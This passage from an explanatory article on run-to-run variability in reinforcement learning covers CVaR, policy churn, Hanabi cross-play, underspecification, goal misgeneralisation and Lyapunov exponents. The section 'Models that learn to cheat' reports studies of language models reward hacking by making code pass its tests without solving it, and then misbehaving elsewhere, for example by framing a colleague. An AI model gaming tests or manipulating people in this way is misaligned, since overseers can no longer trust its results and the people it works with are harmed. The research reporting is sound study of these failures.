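| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| 5th to 95th percentile range | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 8.5 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 4 | 8.5 |

The formula for CVaR matters when many runs have the same return. Chan and colleagues define it as the average of all returns at or below the $q$-quantile. The 25% quantile of the breakfast returns is 10, and no breakfast earns more than 10, so their formula averages every breakfast and gives 8.5. The integral avoids this mistake by averaging only the worst 25%.

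Chan and colleagues ran each frozen policy 30 times on simulated robots and calculated the interquartile range and CVaR of its performance. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance of five algorithms but ranked relatively poorly on both reliability measures. This agrees with the results on Ant, although the worst tenth of 30 runs is only three runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same fixed-policy CVaR for agents that defend computer networks.

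The most detailed recent measurements are in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). The paper studies robots that earn reward for a task and separately incur a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit is 25 per run. Because higher costs are worse, CVaR here is the average cost of the worst ten runs out of 100. On one navigation task, policies trained with the paper's method had a mean cost of 20, which is within the limit, but a CVaR of 204.

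The runs of one HalfCheetah policy split into two groups, much like the Q\*bert players. Of its 200 runs, 85 had a cost over 250, ten times the budget, and a separate cluster had low costs. The policy chose its actions without randomness, so small differences in the starting state probably decided which group a run fell into.

Tetteh and Fleming also trained a robot to reach goals among different numbers of hazards. Its mean return was almost the same with one, four or eight hazards (27.9, 27.3 and 26.8), but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs rose from 41 to 82 to 177. They trained the robot only once for each number of hazards, so the exact trend may not hold up. Still, the mean returns alone would not show how much the worst runs differed.

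CVaR can also hide differences in how often a policy fails and how much harm a failure does. A breakfast robot that failed half the time would have the same worst-10% figure, 0, as one that failed 15% of the time. A robot that failed once in 1,000 days would have 9.9, which looks excellent even if that one failure burnt down the kitchen. It helps to report how often a policy fails as well as how bad its worst runs are. The failure rate alone isn't enough either. With two hazards, Tetteh and Fleming's robot stayed within budget in 94% of runs, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 116.

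The best policy depends on the use. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) compares robots that reliably walk at 90% of top speed with faster ones that fall more often, and argues that neither is better in general.

### Different behaviour with the same return

Flageat and colleagues measure the reproducibility of behaviour separately from that of returns. They describe each run by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground, which takes four numbers for Ant and two for HalfCheetah. They then compute the distance between every pair of runs, collect the distances in a set $D$, and take its MAD:

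$$\mathrm{MAD}_B=\operatorname{median}\big(|D-\operatorname{median}(D)|\big)$$

On Ant, the algorithms ranked much the same for consistency of footfalls as they had for returns. The variant of evolution strategies that rewards consistent returns also produced consistent footfalls, although its training did not reward them. Ordinary evolution strategies did less well on HalfCheetah.

This formula has the same weakness as the MAD of the returns. Suppose the kitchen robot takes the left-hand route to fetch ingredients on 60% of mornings and the right-hand route on 40%. Two randomly chosen mornings match 52% of the time, so the median distance and the behavioural MAD are both 0, even though someone sharing the kitchen would often see the route change. The formula also measures the spread of the distances rather than their size, so a robot that did something equally new every morning could score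 close to zero. The average distance would reflect the variation in both cases.

The researchers also tried a fuller description, which joins all the states of a run into one long list and compares the lists step by step. Both versions of evolution strategies looked less reproducible by this measure than before. The comparison is very sensitive to timing, so two runs with the same gait are far apart if one is half a stride behind the other. In some closed loops, a tiny difference at the start also grows exponentially until the runs have little in common.

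## How differently do separately trained policies behave when their scores match?

Two policies that differ only in their training seed often earn nearly the same score. Researchers have studied how much behaviour differs by comparing snapshots from a single training run and by repeating whole runs with new seeds. The results depend heavily on the test, because policies that look interchangeable in familiar conditions can behave differently when their partner or visual input changes.

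### How much one update changes

Many programs that play Atari games use a network to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. They usually choose the action with the highest estimate, the *greedy action*. Training updates the network's weights millions of times, each time using a small batch of past experience. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the policy a single update changes. They compared the greedy actions before and after one update, using states from the agent's stored experience in 15 games.

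A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states with the DoubleDQN algorithm, and in about 6% with R2D2, which differs from DoubleDQN in many ways. More than 50 practitioners guessed how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. Their median guess was 1,000, while the measured answer was about one.

This *policy churn* continued after performance had levelled off, with each update changing the preferred action in about 5% of states. A developer who stops training one update later can therefore get a policy with the same score but different preferred actions in those states.

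Most of the switches were between actions with different effects, so churn was not just harmless switching between buttons that do the same thing. When Schaul and colleagues gave the agents all 18 Atari actions, many of them redundant in any one game, churn hardly changed. Close calls between actions account for part of it, because churn fell substantially under an algorithm that widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and next-best actions. It fell even more when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear function.

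Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain churn by the weights that a network shares between states. Suppose an update changes the weights of a policy network from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. In a state $\bar{s}$ that was not in the batch, the output changes by approximately

$$\pi_{\phi'}(\bar{s})-\pi_{\phi}(\bar{s})\approx\nabla_{\phi}\pi_{\phi}(\bar{s})^{\top}(\phi'-\phi)$$

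The gradient $\nabla_{\phi}\pi_{\phi}(\bar{s})$ measures how sensitive the output in $\bar{s}$ is to each weight. The weight change $\phi'-\phi$ comes entirely from the states in the batch, and nothing in the training step keeps the product of the two small. In a lookup table with a separate entry for every state, an update would not change the output in states outside the batch.

Tang and Berseth found churn both in algorithms that train a policy directly and in those that estimate the value of actions. They reduced it by penalizing changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of states, and the agents generally learned better. Schaul and colleagues had found that churn can be useful, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different actions. In many games, their agents learned well without any other source of random exploration. These findings are compatible because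 training produces far more churn than is needed for exploration. Schaul and colleagues' agents kept most of the benefit even when the network that chose their actions was refreshed only once every 1,000 updates.

Developers normally freeze the weights before deployment, which ends the churn. Churn therefore matters mainly for teams that keep training a deployed policy, or that replace one snapshot with a slightly later one and assume nothing else has changed.

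### Partners that trained separately

Separately trained agents can differ much more visibly when they have to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players share one score, up to 25, for laying cards in the right order. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints and on what they can infer from their partners' moves. Developers often train Hanabi agents by *self-play*, in which copies of one agent play together and learn from the shared score.

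Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play algorithm of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points when they played with themselves, but only 2.52 when they played with each other, a test known as *cross-play*. The agents had developed private conventions. One agent used a hint about a particular colour as a signal to discard the first card, but its partner responded by playing its second card.

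This well-known result overstates the effect of the seed, because the 12 agents had four different network designs as well as different seeds. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, a published self-play agent scored 23.99 when paired with itself and 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in their seed. This three-point gap probably understates the effect, since the researchers had picked this agent for its good cross-play scores.

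Later experiments separate the two influences. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) changed only the seed and used PPO, a very common training algorithm. PPO's *entropy bonus* rewards a policy during training for keeping its actions random. They compared a small bonus with a much larger one, and removed the randomness from the policies before testing them.

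| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, a change of seed alone ruins a team of four or five, even though every agent plays excellently with copies of itself. With the large bonus, the difference nearly disappears for two to four players and shrinks to about two points for five. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the training settings, and self-play scores are almost useless for predicting it.

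Forkel and colleagues use a small game to show where the incompatibility comes from. Two players each press one of three buttons at once. They earn 2 if both press the first or both press the second, and lose 2 if one presses the first and the other the second. If either player presses the third button, they earn 1. Players who train together settle on the first or the second button and earn 2 either way. If half the training runs settle on each, partners from different runs match half the time, so they average 0, less than the 1 they would earn by always pressing the third button.

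A large entropy bonus makes each player's partner unreliable during training, so agreeing on the first or second button earns less reward and the third becomes the better choice. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, every starting point leads to the same policy. The proof covers policies stored as tables and idealised, continuous training, and it does not guarantee that the shared policy performs well. In another cooperative game, Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

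These experiments use different seeds to stand in for independently developed partners, but robots from two companies would also run different code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the difference in code adds to the loss from different seeds, using a training method designed for unfamiliar partners. The team wrote 22 versions of the program, trained eight seeds of each on the game Yokai, and kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with themselves. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. In this one game and with this one method, different code caused no measurable loss beyond that from different seeds.

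Agents with similar scores can also perform differently with unfamiliar human partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play Hanabi with two agents. One was the self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself. The other came from a group with almost the same average score, 24.06. It had trained with partners for whom the card colours were randomly relabelled, which makes conventions about particular colours useless. The club members averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other.

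### Fifty classifiers and a pixelated photograph

To a Hanabi agent, its partners are part of the environment, so cross-play is already a small distribution shift. Larger shifts are easier to study in image classifiers, which developers can train in large numbers and test on identical pictures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on several kinds of altered or unusual ones.

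| Test photographs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The classifiers are almost indistinguishable on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. If accuracy on the pixelated photographs follows a bell curve, about 95% of the classifiers score between 15% and 24% on them. Choosing the classifier with the best ordinary score would not help find one that handles altered photographs well, because the two scores showed no clear correlation.

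D'Amour and colleagues attribute this spread to underspecification. As with the classifier of birds and cars described earlier, good and bad rules fit the training data equally well, and which one the model learns can depend on the seed. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which using a misleading clue improves the model's score on the training data. For example, a model that diagnosed skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Training again with a new seed wouldn't help, because every model that scores well on such data has to use the ink.

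In the table, both the seed and the classifiers' shared weaknesses appear to affect accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average classifier's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the 2.4-point spread between classifiers. A developer who retrained with new seeds and kept the best classifier would still have one that fails on most pixelated pictures.

Two models can also make different mistakes when their accuracy matches under new conditions. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the 50 classifiers were almost equally accurate, but any two of them disagreed on 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 16% of ordinary photographs.

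More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. A repeat of the test used 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first learned from 300 million images. The copies' average accuracy on pixelated pictures was 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On pictures with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, about 20 times its value on ordinary photographs. The copies shared their early training and differed only in the last stage, so they probably varied less than fully independent ones would.

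### The coin at the end of the level

A policy's actions determine what it encounters next, whereas misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next. A policy can also fail while acting very capably. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the trained agents on levels with the coin somewhere else.

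The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its designers used. Going right had earned exactly the same return in training as getting the coin.

The formal definition separates this from ordinary incompetence by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

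$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}w(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}w(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$, each with a prior weight $w(R)$, and gives the probability that an agent pursuing one of those rewards would produce the trajectory. The right-hand sum gives the probability that the trajectory would come from one of a range of policies $d$ that need not pursue a goal. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if its test reward is low and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the left-hand sum than under the right. On a small grid, this calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got stuck. The sums are far too long to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the researchers inferred the goal from behaviour there.

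One of their tests checked whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, so two networks from the same training run had learned different substitutes for the coin.

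The score on the altered levels is a poor guide to what the agent pursues, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level and an agent can get it without seeking it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper gives the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava as a plausible explanation for the difference.

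Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. Both remedies require the developer to anticipate that the coin's position matters.

### When the seed chooses the goal

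Goal misgeneralisation can occur without any variation between seeds. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with different seeds behaved consistently. A developer who trained ten CoinRun agents and compared them on levels where the coin had been moved would therefore probably see them largely agree, even though all ten had learned the wrong goal. Underspecification, by contrast, concerns variation among the models that a training process can return, whether or not any of them pursues a coherent goal.

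In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) used more than 1,000 agents in a simple maze to show that policies with matching scores can behave differently. They trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, varying only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then put two objects in the maze, a line of another colour and a yellow gem, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

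When the line was red, most agents went for the yellow gem. When it was green, many went for the line and others for the gem, and most still found their way efficiently. The researchers attribute this to how computers store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will also respond to a green line. Both habits work equally well in training, and the seed determines which one an agent learns.

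This explanation fits the data only partly. Among agents trained on a plain black background, a preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the gem over a red line. Some agents followed no obvious rule. The researchers trained another 512 agents to find a white line, and exactly one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 is the true rate, a team that trained 100 agents would have an 82% chance of seeing no such agent.

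| | Different seeds behave much alike | Different seeds behave differently |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, with an unintended goal | CoinRun agents that run past the coin | Maze agents that choose between a green line and a yellow gem |
| Less capable | Classifiers on photographs with changed brightness | Classifiers on pixelated photographs |

A comparison between seeds can reveal the problems in the right-hand column, but agreement between seeds does not rule out those on the left.

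### Language models from different seeds

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If more training always brought models' predictions closer to the patterns in the text they learn from, models trained with different random seeds should end up making the same predictions.

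Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on models with between 14 million and 410 million adjustable weights, using five seeds of each size. They measured the difference between two models' predictions $p$ and $p'$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every possible next word $w$ the same probability:

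$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_{w}p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

The models started out with nearly uniform guesses. Between about training steps 16 and 256, they rapidly became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while learning to use a word's context. Their predictions became more accurate throughout, even during the later period when the models were becoming less alike.

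After step 2,000 the larger models slowly converged again, and the largest did so fastest. The smallest ended up about as far apart as they began. Across seeds, the models' predictions converged on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the", but still differed on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of the meaning.

This is the best evidence here that seeds could matter less as models grow. But the trend covers only small models, and current systems are vastly larger. It also describes average agreement on the next word, and a behaviour that matters for safety may depend on a few rare words. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the same data and safety training, the prompts a model fails on depend strongly on its pretraining run. The correlation was 0.98 between models that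 differed only in their post-training seed and 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds.

Models trained from different seeds can also learn different associations. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times, then trained 20 separate copies of each version on a pronoun task. All 100 models identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. They then measured how closely each model's tendency to link professions with men or women followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though the sentences contained enough information to identify the right person without relying on such links.

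### Models that learn to cheat

Deliberate choices, like the arbitrary choice of seed, can alter behaviour elsewhere while leaving the training score unchanged. Some language models learn *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Such a model can then behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

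MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that the wording of the training prompt can prevent this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the comparison with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and known loopholes, so cheating was the easy way to earn reward. In a second set of runs, they also told the model in the prompt that passing the tests was its only goal and that exploiting them was acceptable in this case. In a third set, they closed the loopholes. They trained five models under each condition.

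The models were then tested in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model was a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more often than models that had never learned to cheat, while models that had cheated with permission misbehaved about as often as those that had never learned. The effect of the same kind of exploit therefore depended on how the prompt had described it.

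Another comparison in the paper holds the rate of cheating nearly constant. Before the programming stage, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. By the end of that stage, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time, with or without the documents. Overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents, and from 0.37 to 0.55 for the four runs with them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four puts the four highest scores together, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

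The documents had the opposite effect from the one intended, even though the models expressed approval of reward hacking when asked. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour in general, but there are other possible reasons. The models that had read them learned to cheat sooner, so they spent more of their training being rewarded for it. They also misbehaved somewhat more in one test before the programming stage began, although the overall difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

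The benefit of permission may not be general either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Work on emergent misalignment from other kinds of training also gives mixed results:

- In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), changes to the learning schedule made little difference to models trained on risky financial advice. How well a model had learned the training data mattered much more, which is evidence that different training runs can converge on the same bad behaviour.
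- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover from it quickly after a little corrective training, and most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the responses.

The misalignment score averages over different kinds of behaviour, so it can hide differences just as expected return does. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, in eight models and with 13 sets of training data. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different profiles across the eight kinds of behaviour.

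## Why can a tiny disturbance change a whole trajectory?

Even without randomness, a tiny difference in the Walker's starting pose can lead to a completely different run. This happens when the closed loop amplifies small differences. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast they grow or shrink.

### How an error travels round the loop

Suppose the Walker starts a run leaning a thousandth of a degree further forward than in an earlier run. Its network receives slightly different numbers and outputs slightly different torques. One step later, the two runs differ both because the robot was already leaning differently and because its motors pushed differently. That combined difference enters the next observation, and the cycle repeats at every step.

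Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, contrast this with *open-loop control*, in which a machine carries out a fixed list of actions whatever happens. An open-loop robot can't correct its errors, but its reactions can't make them worse either. For a simple closed loop, they use the rule $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$ with the policy $a_t=Ks_t$, which together give

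$$s_{t+1}=(A+BK)\,s_t$$

If the state is a single number, each step multiplies the gap between two runs by $A+BK$. With $A=1.1$, $B=1$ and no control, the gap grows by 10% per step. A policy with $K=-0.3$ changes the multiplier to 0.8, so the gap shrinks. A policy with $K=-2.3$ pushes in the right direction but too hard. Its multiplier is −1.2, so the gap changes sign and grows by 20% at each step.

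For a robot, the multiplier is a matrix that changes from state to state. If $f$ is the simulator's rule for the next state, a small gap $\delta_t$ becomes

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}\right)\delta_t$$

The derivative $\partial f/\partial s$ is the effect of the gap itself, and the product after it is the effect of the changed action. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) leaves out the product to measure how fast disturbances would grow if the policy did not respond to them.

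### One environment, two policies

The policy alone can determine whether gaps between trajectories grow. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) uses an environment whose state is one number between 0 and 1, with the rule $s_{t+1}=(1-s_t)\,a_t$. The policy is $a_t=\theta s_t$, with one adjustable weight, $\theta$.

With $\theta=2.5$, the state settles at 0.6 from any starting value between 0 and 1, and near 0.6 each step halves the gap between two runs. With $\theta=4$, the gap doubles on average, although it shrinks on some steps. The table shows two runs with $\theta=4$ that start 0.0001 apart.

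| Step | Run from 0.3 | Run from 0.3001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |

Twelve doublings would turn 0.0001 into 0.41, which happens to match the table almost exactly. The gap can't keep doubling for much longer, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. Once the doubling stops, the gap rises and falls irregularly.

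### The Lyapunov exponents

Suppose a trajectory and a disturbed copy start a distance $d_0$ apart, and $d_t$ is the distance between them after $t$ steps. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* is

$$\lambda_1=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\ln G_t}{t},\qquad G_t=\lim_{d_0\to 0}\frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

$G_t$ is how many times larger a tiny gap has become after $t$ steps. Its natural logarithm divided by $t$ is the average growth rate per step, $\lambda_1$, so a small gap $d_0$ becomes roughly $d_0e^{\lambda_1 t}$. In the example above, $\lambda_1$ is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) with $\theta=4$, and −0.69 with $\theta=2.5$.

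The definition takes the limit as the initial gap goes to zero before the limit as time goes to infinity. In the opposite order, a gap of fixed size would soon stop growing because the states are bounded, and dividing by an ever larger $t$ would bring the calculated growth rate to zero.

A state with $n$ numbers has $n$ exponents. To picture them, imagine a tiny ball of starting states around the Walker's true one. As the run proceeds, the closed loop stretches the ball in some directions and squeezes it in others, which turns it into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The largest, $\lambda_1$, soon dominates the length of the ellipsoid, and the sum of them all, $\lambda_\Sigma$, is the growth rate of its volume. Young and Pugeault classify closed loops by the two signs:

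| Maximal exponent $\lambda_1$ | Sum of exponents $\lambda_\Sigma$ | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable: nearby trajectories converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic: nearby trajectories separate but stay in a bounded region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable: nearby trajectories separate without limit |

This table is a useful shortcut, but the sum does not establish whether trajectories stay bounded. A system that doubles one number at every step and divides another by ten has exponents of 0.69 and −2.30. Their sum is negative, yet the first number grows without limit. The example with $\theta=4$ has a single, positive exponent, so its sum is positive even though it stays between 0 and 1 and is a textbook case of chaos. For a robot in a simulator, it is safer to check directly that positions and speeds stay within limits. Wang and colleagues also point out that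 a positive exponent does not always mean chaos. A pencil balanced on its tip has one because any slight tilt grows until the pencil falls.

A maximal exponent of zero means that gaps between nearby trajectories neither grow nor shrink exponentially. The Walker's exponent can't fall below zero when it walks, because its observation leaves out its horizontal position. A Walker that starts a centimetre further along stays a centimetre ahead, however regular its gait.

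### Estimating the exponents

Nobody can take the limits on a computer, so researchers estimate the exponents from finite runs. Benettin and colleagues (1980), in *Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents for smooth dynamical systems and for hamiltonian systems*, described the standard method. For the maximal exponent alone, it works like this:

1. Copy the state and move the copy a small distance $d_0$ away.
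2. Run both for a few steps, $\tau$.
3. Measure the new gap $d_k$ and record $\ln(d_k/d_0)$.
4. Move the copy back to distance $d_0$ from the original, keeping the direction of the gap.
5. Repeat $K$ times, add up the logarithms and divide by the total number of steps:

$$\lambda_1\approx\frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{d_k}{d_0}$$

Without the rescaling in the fourth step, the estimate would be far too low. Suppose the true exponent is 0.16 and the gap starts at 0.0001 and can't exceed 1. The gap stops growing after about 58 steps, so over 1,000 steps the measured rate would be $\ln(10{,}000)/1{,}000$, or 0.009. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) describes a version that tracks the gap with derivatives instead of a second trajectory, which researchers found more reliable and efficient. That version also needs rescaling, because the calculated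 gap grows without limit and soon becomes too large for the computer to store.

To find all the exponents, the method starts with one small disturbance for each number in the state, so the Walker needs 18. Left alone, all 18 would turn towards the direction that grows fastest, so at every pause the computer *re-orthonormalises* them. It keeps the direction of the first disturbance, removes from each later one whatever is parallel to those before it, and then resets all the lengths. The average logarithm of each length before the reset gives one exponent. According to Benettin and colleagues, researchers could compute only the maximal exponent before this work.

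Young and Pugeault applied the method to trained policies, using 20 starting states and disturbances of 0.0001. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a reset every ten steps. At an exponent of 0.16, a gap grows about fivefold between resets, to 0.0005, which is still small.

Small exponents take much longer to estimate. Skokos explains that the error of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, apart from noise. If the gap between two trajectories grows in proportion to time, the true exponent is zero, but the estimate after 1,000 steps is about $\ln(1{,}000)/1{,}000$, or 0.007. An estimate of a few thousandths from a run of that length could therefore mean either slow chaos or no chaos.

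### How far ahead can anyone predict?

If a gap grows from $d_0$ at rate $\lambda_1$, it reaches size $D$ after

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\ln\frac{D}{d_0}$$

steps. An exponent of 0.16 is about the average that Young and Pugeault measured for one algorithm on the Walker's walking task. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 reaches size 1 after $\ln(10{,}000)/0.16$, or about 58 steps. If the gap were all in one joint angle, size 1 would be one radian, or 57 degrees.

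A better sensor helps surprisingly little. Making it ten times more precise adds $\ln(10)/0.16$, or about 14 steps, however good it was already.

| Initial gap | Steps until the gap reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58 |
| 0.00001 | 72 |
| 0.0000001 | 101 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 230 |

The last two rows show disturbances about the size of the rounding errors in the two most common computer number formats. Two computers that round differently could therefore produce entirely different trajectories well before the end of a 1,000-step run, even with the same starting state and weights.

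These figures assume steady growth, but real gaps grow unevenly. The size of a gap also depends on the choice of units, since a Walker's state mixes metres, radians and speeds. This choice doesn't affect the exponent, because the logarithm of a constant factor shrinks to zero when divided by an ever longer time.

The *Lyapunov time*, $1/\lambda_1$, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of 2.72. Here it is 6.25 steps, so the 58 steps in the example are about nine Lyapunov times. It is more useful as a unit for comparing systems than as a limit on how far ahead one can predict. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless, but that is too pessimistic if the initial measurement is good.

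Some properties of a chaotic system are still predictable. Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that two chaotic trajectories can separate completely and still visit the same states equally often. In the example with $\theta=4$, almost every starting state leads to a run that spends a third of its time below 0.25. An engineer could confidently forecast that share, but not whether the state will be below 0.25 at step 60.

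### Footsteps and sharp decisions

Contact with the ground is a further problem for walking robots. When two Walkers follow nearly the same path, one may swing its foot just clear of the floor while the other catches its toe. The floor pushes back on only one of them, so the gap between them can jump within a single step. The exponential formula does not describe such jumps, because it assumes that halving a small initial gap halves every later gap.

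A policy's network can have a similar effect. Where its output changes steeply with the observation, $\partial\pi/\partial s$ is large, and the robot may over-correct like the policy with $K=-2.3$. In the extreme case, the output jumps. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value is a discontinuous step function. Where two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the observation can change which one the policy picks.

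A jump in the policy's action can separate trajectories even when every exponent is negative. Suppose the state follows $s_{t+1}=0.5s_t+0.5a_t$, and the policy chooses $a=1$ when the state is above zero and $a=-1$ otherwise. Each step halves the gap between two runs on the same side of zero, so the exponent is −0.69 and the loop counts as stable according to the table of signs. But runs that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001 approach 1 and −1 respectively. Estimating the exponent from small disturbances would not reveal this unless one of them crossed zero.

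The reward also affects stability. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) argues that trajectories converge only when the reward constrains every dimension of the state. The reward for balancing a pole at a fixed point does this, because any deviation lowers the reward. The walking reward for the suite's humanoid robot constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed, so training does little to teach the policy to correct an unusual arm position. Missing constraints explain why some gaps between trajectories never close, but a gap grows only if something in the loop also amplifies errors, such as falling, over-correction or contact with the ground. For example, the Walker's horizontal position is unconstrained, and a gap there persists without growing.

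### Small changes to the policy itself

Training causes another kind of disturbance, a small change to the policy's weights rather than to the state. The new weights produce slightly different torques at the first step, and from then on the two trajectories separate much as if someone had nudged the robot.

Wang and colleagues worked out what this does to the expected return $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for all the weights. They consider deterministic policies in endless, discounted runs, with bounded states and rewards that don't jump. A small gap grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step, while the discount multiplies the importance of each step's reward by $\gamma$. If the discount wins, the effects of a small change add up to something small. This happens when

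$$\lambda_1<-\ln\gamma$$

The objective is then guaranteed to have no cliffs, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the return by at most a fixed multiple of its size. If $\lambda_1$ is larger than $-\ln\gamma$, the guarantee is much weaker:

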